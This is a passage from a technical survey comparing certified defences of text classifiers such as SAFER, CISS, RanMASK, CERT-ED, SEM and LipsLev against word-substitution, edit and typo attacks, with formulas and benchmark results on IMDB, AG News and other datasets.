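Ye and colleagues report 87.35% certified accuracy for BERT on IMDB. Zhao and colleagues report 76.45% for CISS and put it 7.2 points above the runner-up, which is SAFER. Both allow every word to change at once, but they use different substitution sets:

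| Method | Certified with Ye and colleagues' sets (%) | Certified with Jia and colleagues' sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small CNN trained with IBP | 79.74 | 68.60 |
| SAFER with BERT | 87.35 | 69.20 |
| CISS with BERT | – | 76.45 |

Ye and colleagues accept a substitute only if its vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word's. Zhao and colleagues used Jia and colleagues' larger substitute sets without the language-model filter. With this change, the IBP-trained CNN loses 11 points and SAFER loses 18. Zhao and colleagues also required a lower error rate, but with 5,000 copies this would raise SAFER's safety margin by only about 0.01.

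SAFER is probably affected more because it depends on chains of synonyms. Jia and colleagues' neighbour lists link over a third of the vocabulary, including both "good" and "bad", into a single group. A small sampling set covers only part of this group, which reduces the overlaps, while a large one includes unrelated words. Zhao and colleagues report that making SAFER more robust lowered its clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

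CISS therefore works better on the harder synonym sets, but not necessarily on easier ones. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) built synonym sets from similar word vectors, as Ye and colleagues had done, and reran both methods with BERT on IMDB. SAFER reached 86.4% with 50 synonyms per word and 75.8% with 250, while CISS stayed between 82.4% and 84.8%. But reruns by competitors deserve some caution. In the same paper, CISS certified only 25.6% of IMDB reviews that TextFooler had already altered, whereas SAFER certified 83.8%.

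### Hiding words

SAFER and CISS require the defender to know which synonyms an attacker may use. RanMASK, by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, does not, because it hides randomly chosen words from the model instead of replacing them. If all the words an attacker has changed are hidden, the model receives the same input as it would from the original text with those positions hidden, whatever the new words are.

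Take a news item of 40 words with 90% of them hidden, so that the model sees four, and an attacker who has changed five. The chance that all four visible words are among the 35 unchanged ones is

(35/40) · (34/39) · (33/38) · (32/37) = 0.57

At most 43% of the votes can change, so a class with more than 93% of the votes will keep its majority. With seven changed words, up to 55% of the votes can change, so even a unanimous vote does not guarantee a majority.

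With RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the AG News items against any change of five words, and more than half of the SST-2 sentences against any change of two. *MaskPure* (2024) reports RanMASK's results on AG News at several masking rates. Raising the share of hidden words from 40% to 90% increased the median certificate from one word to five but lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 91.1%.

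These certificates are slightly less strict than the calculation above. Zeng and colleagues multiply the share of votes at risk by the fraction of those votes that originally went to the winning class, which they approximate by that class's share of all votes. An attacker could make the real fraction higher by picking the words that most favour the winning class.

Covering every possible replacement also has a drawback for sentiment classification, because the allowed changes include "good" to "bad". A certified short review may therefore keep its label when the correct label has changed. The problem is smaller for topic classification, because replacing five words rarely turns a sports report into business news. *RobustMask* (2025) extends the approach beyond classification, using random masking to certify models that rank documents by relevance.

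### Deleting words

A certificate based on hiding words fails if an attacker inserts even one word, because this changes the text's length. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024; not the Huang of the typo experiments) instead deletes each word with probability p, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa then classifies what is left. If an inserted word is deleted, the remaining text could also have come from the original.

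The certificate covers edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. All r edited words disappear together with probability pʳ, so an attack can shift a class's vote share by at most 1 − pʳ. As in SAFER, the gap between the top two classes must be at least twice this, which gives

pʳ ≥ 1 − gap / 2

With p = 0.9 and a gap of 0.9, the largest whole number r is 5. A unanimous vote gives r = 6, the maximum for any text at this deletion rate.

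The table compares RanMASK and CERT-ED on RoBERTa, at the masking or deletion rate that the paper highlights for each dataset. Each cell gives clean accuracy and the median number of certified changes, which are word replacements for RanMASK and edits of any kind for CERT-ED.

| Data | No defence (%) | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.8 | 93.9% / 2 | 93.3% / 2 |
| IMDB | 93.5 | 86.9% / 2 | 88.3% / 2 |
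| Spam emails | 98.0 | 97.7% / 6 | 97.8% / 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 99.2 | 97.9% / 6 | 98.3% / 6 |
| Satirical news | 94.2 | 90.1% / 7 | 92.1% / 8 |

On spam and unreliable news, the median text is certified against six edits, the maximum, and accuracy barely falls even though the model sees only about a tenth of the words. Accuracy falls most on IMDB, which *CERT-ED* suggests is because sentiment depends more on single words such as "not". A spammer can easily exceed six edits by adding a whole paragraph.

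### Noise designed for each kind of edit

Zhang and colleagues use a different random change for each type of attack. Against substitutions, their method draws close synonyms more often than distant ones. Against reordering, it shuffles the words within groups. Against insertions, it shuffles the text and adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors, and against deletions, it shuffles the text and blanks out random vectors. With BERT on IMDB and the least noise, certified accuracy was 89.6% for substitutions, 92.2% for reordering, 90.8% for insertions and 91.4% for deletions.

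Strong noise made BERT hard to train. On IMDB, accuracy at the highest noise level was 50%, no better than guessing, but rose to 84% when training began from a model already trained with weaker noise. IBP training similarly benefits from enlarging the box gradually.

The 89.6% for substitutions looks better than SAFER's 87.35%, but it comes with a weaker promise. Zhang and colleagues number each word's synonyms from the closest outwards and limit the sum of these numbers over the whole text. With s synonyms per word and an upper limit p_B on the runner-up's vote share, the largest certified sum for two classes is

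(s / 5) · ln( 1 / (2p_B) )

For s = 50 and p_B = 5%, the sum is 23, enough to replace 23 words with their closest synonym or five words with their fourth closest. The method draws 100,000 copies per text, and even if all of them agree, the sum is about 89. The average IMDB review in the data has 215 words, so this certificate can't cover replacing every word, even with its closest synonym. With s = 250 it can, but certified accuracy falls to 78.8%. The main results have no stated minimum sum, so they probably count every text with any certificate.

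*CERT-ED* objects that the certificates for insertions and deletions certify nothing for texts of more than two words. A count of word movements supports this. Zhang and colleagues treat an insertion at the front of an n-word text as moving a word from the end to the front, which moves that word n − 1 places and each of the others one place. The total is 2(n − 1), which is greater than n when n is more than two, and their formula for reordering never certifies a total above n.

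The objection is right about the formula, but the classifier itself may be more robust. If the shuffle covers the whole text, every order of the same words gives the same random copies, so reordering can't affect the vote. The remaining limit is the distance between word vectors. At a certified distance of 2, BERT could withstand about 53% of random insertions among a word's five closest neighbours, but only 11% among the closest 50, so the certificate mostly doesn't cover insertions of unrelated words.

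### One code for all synonyms

A defender can replace each group of synonyms with a single word before the text reaches the model, instead of sampling synonyms. Wang, Jin and colleagues call this the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM). If "good", "great" and "fine" all become "good", swapping one for another doesn't change the encoded text. BERT needs only ordinary fine-tuning on the encoded texts and one run per prediction.

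Giving the same code to every pair of neighbours would merge "good" with "bad" through the chains that Jia and colleagues found. SEM assigns codes in a way that usually breaks these chains:

1. Go through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the rarest, skipping words that already have a code.
2. Give the word the code of its closest synonym that has one. If none has a code, the word becomes its own code.
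3. Pass this code on to all its synonyms that don't have one yet.

For each word, SEM considers at most ten synonyms within a fixed distance in counter-fitted vector space. Suppose the only neighbouring pairs are "good" and "fine", "fine" and "mediocre", and "mediocre" and "bad". If SEM processes "good" and "bad" first, "fine" gets the same code as "good", and "mediocre" gets the same code as "bad". In the order "good", "fine", "mediocre", "bad", all four words would share one code, because "mediocre" would get its code from "fine" and "bad" would get the same code from "mediocre". Starting with frequent words makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In experiments on IMDB, a random order made the classifiers much less robust.

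Breaking a chain also leaves some substitutions that change the code. In the first order, an attacker can still do this by replacing "fine" with "mediocre". SEM therefore gives no automatic certificate, and Wang, Jin and colleagues report only accuracy under attack. With BERT on IMDB, SEM scored 89.3% under each of three synonym attacks, compared with 24.5% to 40.7% without a defence. Clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.5%. On AG News, SEM scored 88.5% under all three attacks.

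A defender could still get an exact certificate for many texts by listing the codes each word's substitutes can have. If 17 words in a 20-word text have only one possible code and the other three have two, the perturbation set maps to 2³ = 8 encoded texts, and the defender can check them all with eight runs of BERT. This certificate has no sampling error and applies to BERT together with the encoder. It becomes impractical when many words lie next to a break in a chain.

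RobEn (Robust Encodings), which Jones and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the same principle against typos. It maps sentences to a smaller set of encodings, so a misspelled word and the correct one can reach the model in the same form.

Merging words also discards differences in meaning. To show that this does little harm, Wang, Jin and colleagues replaced a random 10% of the words in AG News items with arbitrary words, and a CNN lost 2.4 points of accuracy. This is weak evidence for sentiment classification, where a single word matters more than it does in classifying news by topic. The small loss of clean accuracy on IMDB is better evidence for that task.

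### Limiting the effect of each edit

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If one edit can change the gap between the top two logits by at most G, a text with gap g keeps its label for any number of edits up to g / G, rounded down. With G = 1 and a gap of 2.3, the certificate covers two edits. Computing it takes one run of the classifier and no sampling.

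*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* applies this to inserted, deleted and replaced characters. Its method, LipsLev, finds a constant for each layer and multiplies the constants together. During training, it divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, so that G is at most 1 for the whole network. The tested classifiers are tiny. They represent each character with 150 numbers and have one convolutional layer of 100 filters and a final affine layer.

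The table gives the results for the version with the most certified texts at one edit. For Fake-News, the experiments used only 50 texts.

| Data | Clean (%) | Exhaustive, one edit (%) | Certified, one edit (%) | Certified, two edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 |

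A certificate for an AG News item took about a hundredth of a second, while trying every single edit took 29 seconds. But the bound fails to certify many robust texts, except on Fake-News. Keeping G at 1 also greatly reduces accuracy. The constrained networks classified 63% to 67% of held-out SST-2 sentences correctly, compared with 86% to 89% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

The paper gives three reasons why the method doesn't yet work for transformers. A transformer's tokenizer groups characters into tokens, so one typo can change several of them at once, and no Lipschitz constant is known for that step. Transformers that read single characters avoid the tokenizer but do poorly on tasks such as IMDB. Standard self-attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the defender would have to modify it or compute a separate bound around each text.
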